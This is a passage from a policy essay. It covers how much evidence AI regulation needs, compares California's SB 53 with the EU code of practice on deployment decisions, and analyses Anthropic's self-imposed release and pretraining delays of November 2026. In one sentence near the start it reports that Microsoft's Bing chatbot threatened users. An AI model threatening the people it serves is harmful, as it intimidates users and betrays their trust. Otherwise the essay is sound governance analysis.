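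In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Researchers study what they can easily measure, which leaves out many effects on society. And a danger without precedent produces no evidence until it occurs. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Nine successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%, but engineers neglected warnings partly because of them. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

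The paper distinguishes *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from *process* rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 goals for process rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

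Bommasani's side has since moved closer to this position, or at least stated its own more fully. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that when experts disagree, policymakers should look for ways to get evidence faster. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an interview about the article, concedes that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation.

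After his veto, Newsom asked for an expert report, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It counts modelling, simulations, history and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harm. It calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and says policymakers should be able to change both a threshold's value and the metric it uses. On this view, evidence can support a tier even without outcome data, and the people who run the tier have a duty to collect more evidence.

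Both sides would now accept most of the 15 goals, so the remaining disagreement is about expensive rules. The burden a rule imposes is a better guide to how much evidence it needs than whether it governs substance or process. A compulsory classifier seems to be a process rule because it limits how a company offers its model, but it could cost $50 million and obstruct honest users, while registering a model costs almost nothing.

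A legal ban on deploying a model is clearly substantive regulation, and Casper and colleagues allow that ignorance can be a reason to delay regulation of that kind. Their argument therefore supports requiring tests and reports much more strongly than it supports withholding permission to deploy. To justify withholding permission, a regulator also has to decide who should bear the burden of proof.

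### What the laws ask developers to justify

Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in September 2025. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July the same year. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California's Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Large developers publish how they set and assess thresholds, which may have several tiers | Signatories define measurable tiers for each major risk, or other criteria if tiers do not suit it, and justify them |
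| Decision to deploy | They describe how they review their safeguards as part of the decision, and publish summaries of their risk assessments | They proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, with a safety margin, and send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification |
| What would overturn the decision | They need not say | They describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold |
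| Evidence from use | They report critical safety incidents to the state | They monitor models after release and report serious incidents |
| Maximum acceptable risk | None stated | None stated |

California mainly requires developers to explain themselves and to follow their own frameworks. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can comply by publishing a lax standard for deployment in its framework and following it.

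The code treats permission to deploy as a separate question from which safeguards to require, and it requires developers to argue that their safeguards are sufficient. Developers must also state in advance what would invalidate that argument, which a provisional tier needs. But the signatory decides what risk is acceptable and does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree. In the invented example, a developer could choose a limit of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Because the code sets no numerical limit, the AI Office would have to challenge the developer's reasons.

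Neither text requires outcome calibration, but both require incident reports, so regulators may eventually have data on the lesser harms.

A developer can also argue for deploying a model without claiming that the risk is low, by saying that the model adds little danger because competitors already offer similar ones. Anthropic's current policy allows this argument, and GovAI notes that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report that relies on it. The company can even report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and proceed anyway. The argument may be true for each company, but if they all rely on it, they can all release dangerous models without any of them having to show that the total risk is acceptable.

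### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Amodei's essay of November 30 describes three decisions in which a company recently withheld permission from itself. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so January is the earliest month for training the next model, not a release date. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) separates the three decisions correctly, but some news reports conflated them. CyberScoop, for instance, applied the delay to the release of a finished model.

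| Decision | Stated reason | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers are below the standard that Anthropic thinks more capable models need | Better classifiers |
| Limit the use of one frontier model inside the company | Staff needed time to test it and strengthen monitoring and controls | Completion of that work |
| Move pretraining of the next model from November to January | Anthropic wants better security for its model weights and better alignment | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

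Anthropic delayed pretraining without an incident prompting it. Amodei wrote that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also made its release decision without waiting for evidence that anyone had misused the model. It did not need that evidence, because one important safeguard that falls short is enough reason to withhold permission. Granting permission requires confidence in the whole set of safeguards.

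None of the three decisions came with a public test that outsiders could apply. The progress Anthropic reported is mostly a record of effort. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These steps are good, but the number of repairs does not show how many weaknesses remain or whether a capable thief could still get in. Anthropic could publish a security target, such as how long its defences must hold against a hired team of attackers.

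The delays do have a downside. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Smaller research projects continued, though, and he expects them to make up some of the lost time. Investors were not alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

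Amodei wants legislation to require such restraint. Ortutay reports that one option he proposes is to stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless they also make "corresponding improvements" in safety and security. CyberScoop reports that he prefers this to limiting the computing power companies can use for research, because it rewards them for building safer systems.

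A "corresponding" improvement in safeguards can still leave too much risk. Suppose an older model without safeguards had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and its safeguards removed 90% of that risk. A new model is ten times as dangerous, but its safeguards remove 99% of the risk, so the remaining risk is still 1 in 10,000. That is acceptable if it was acceptable for the older model, but if it was already too high, the law would permit the same mistake again. A rule for permitting deployment therefore has to state how much risk may remain, because that limit can't be derived from a comparison with the previous model.

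Amodei also argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, but strongly agrees with Amodei on this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such a rule would help to keep requiring safeguards separate from permitting deployment, because a company that had installed every required safeguard could still be at fault for releasing the model. But courts award damages only after the harm, and a company may be unable to pay for a $100 billion disaster.
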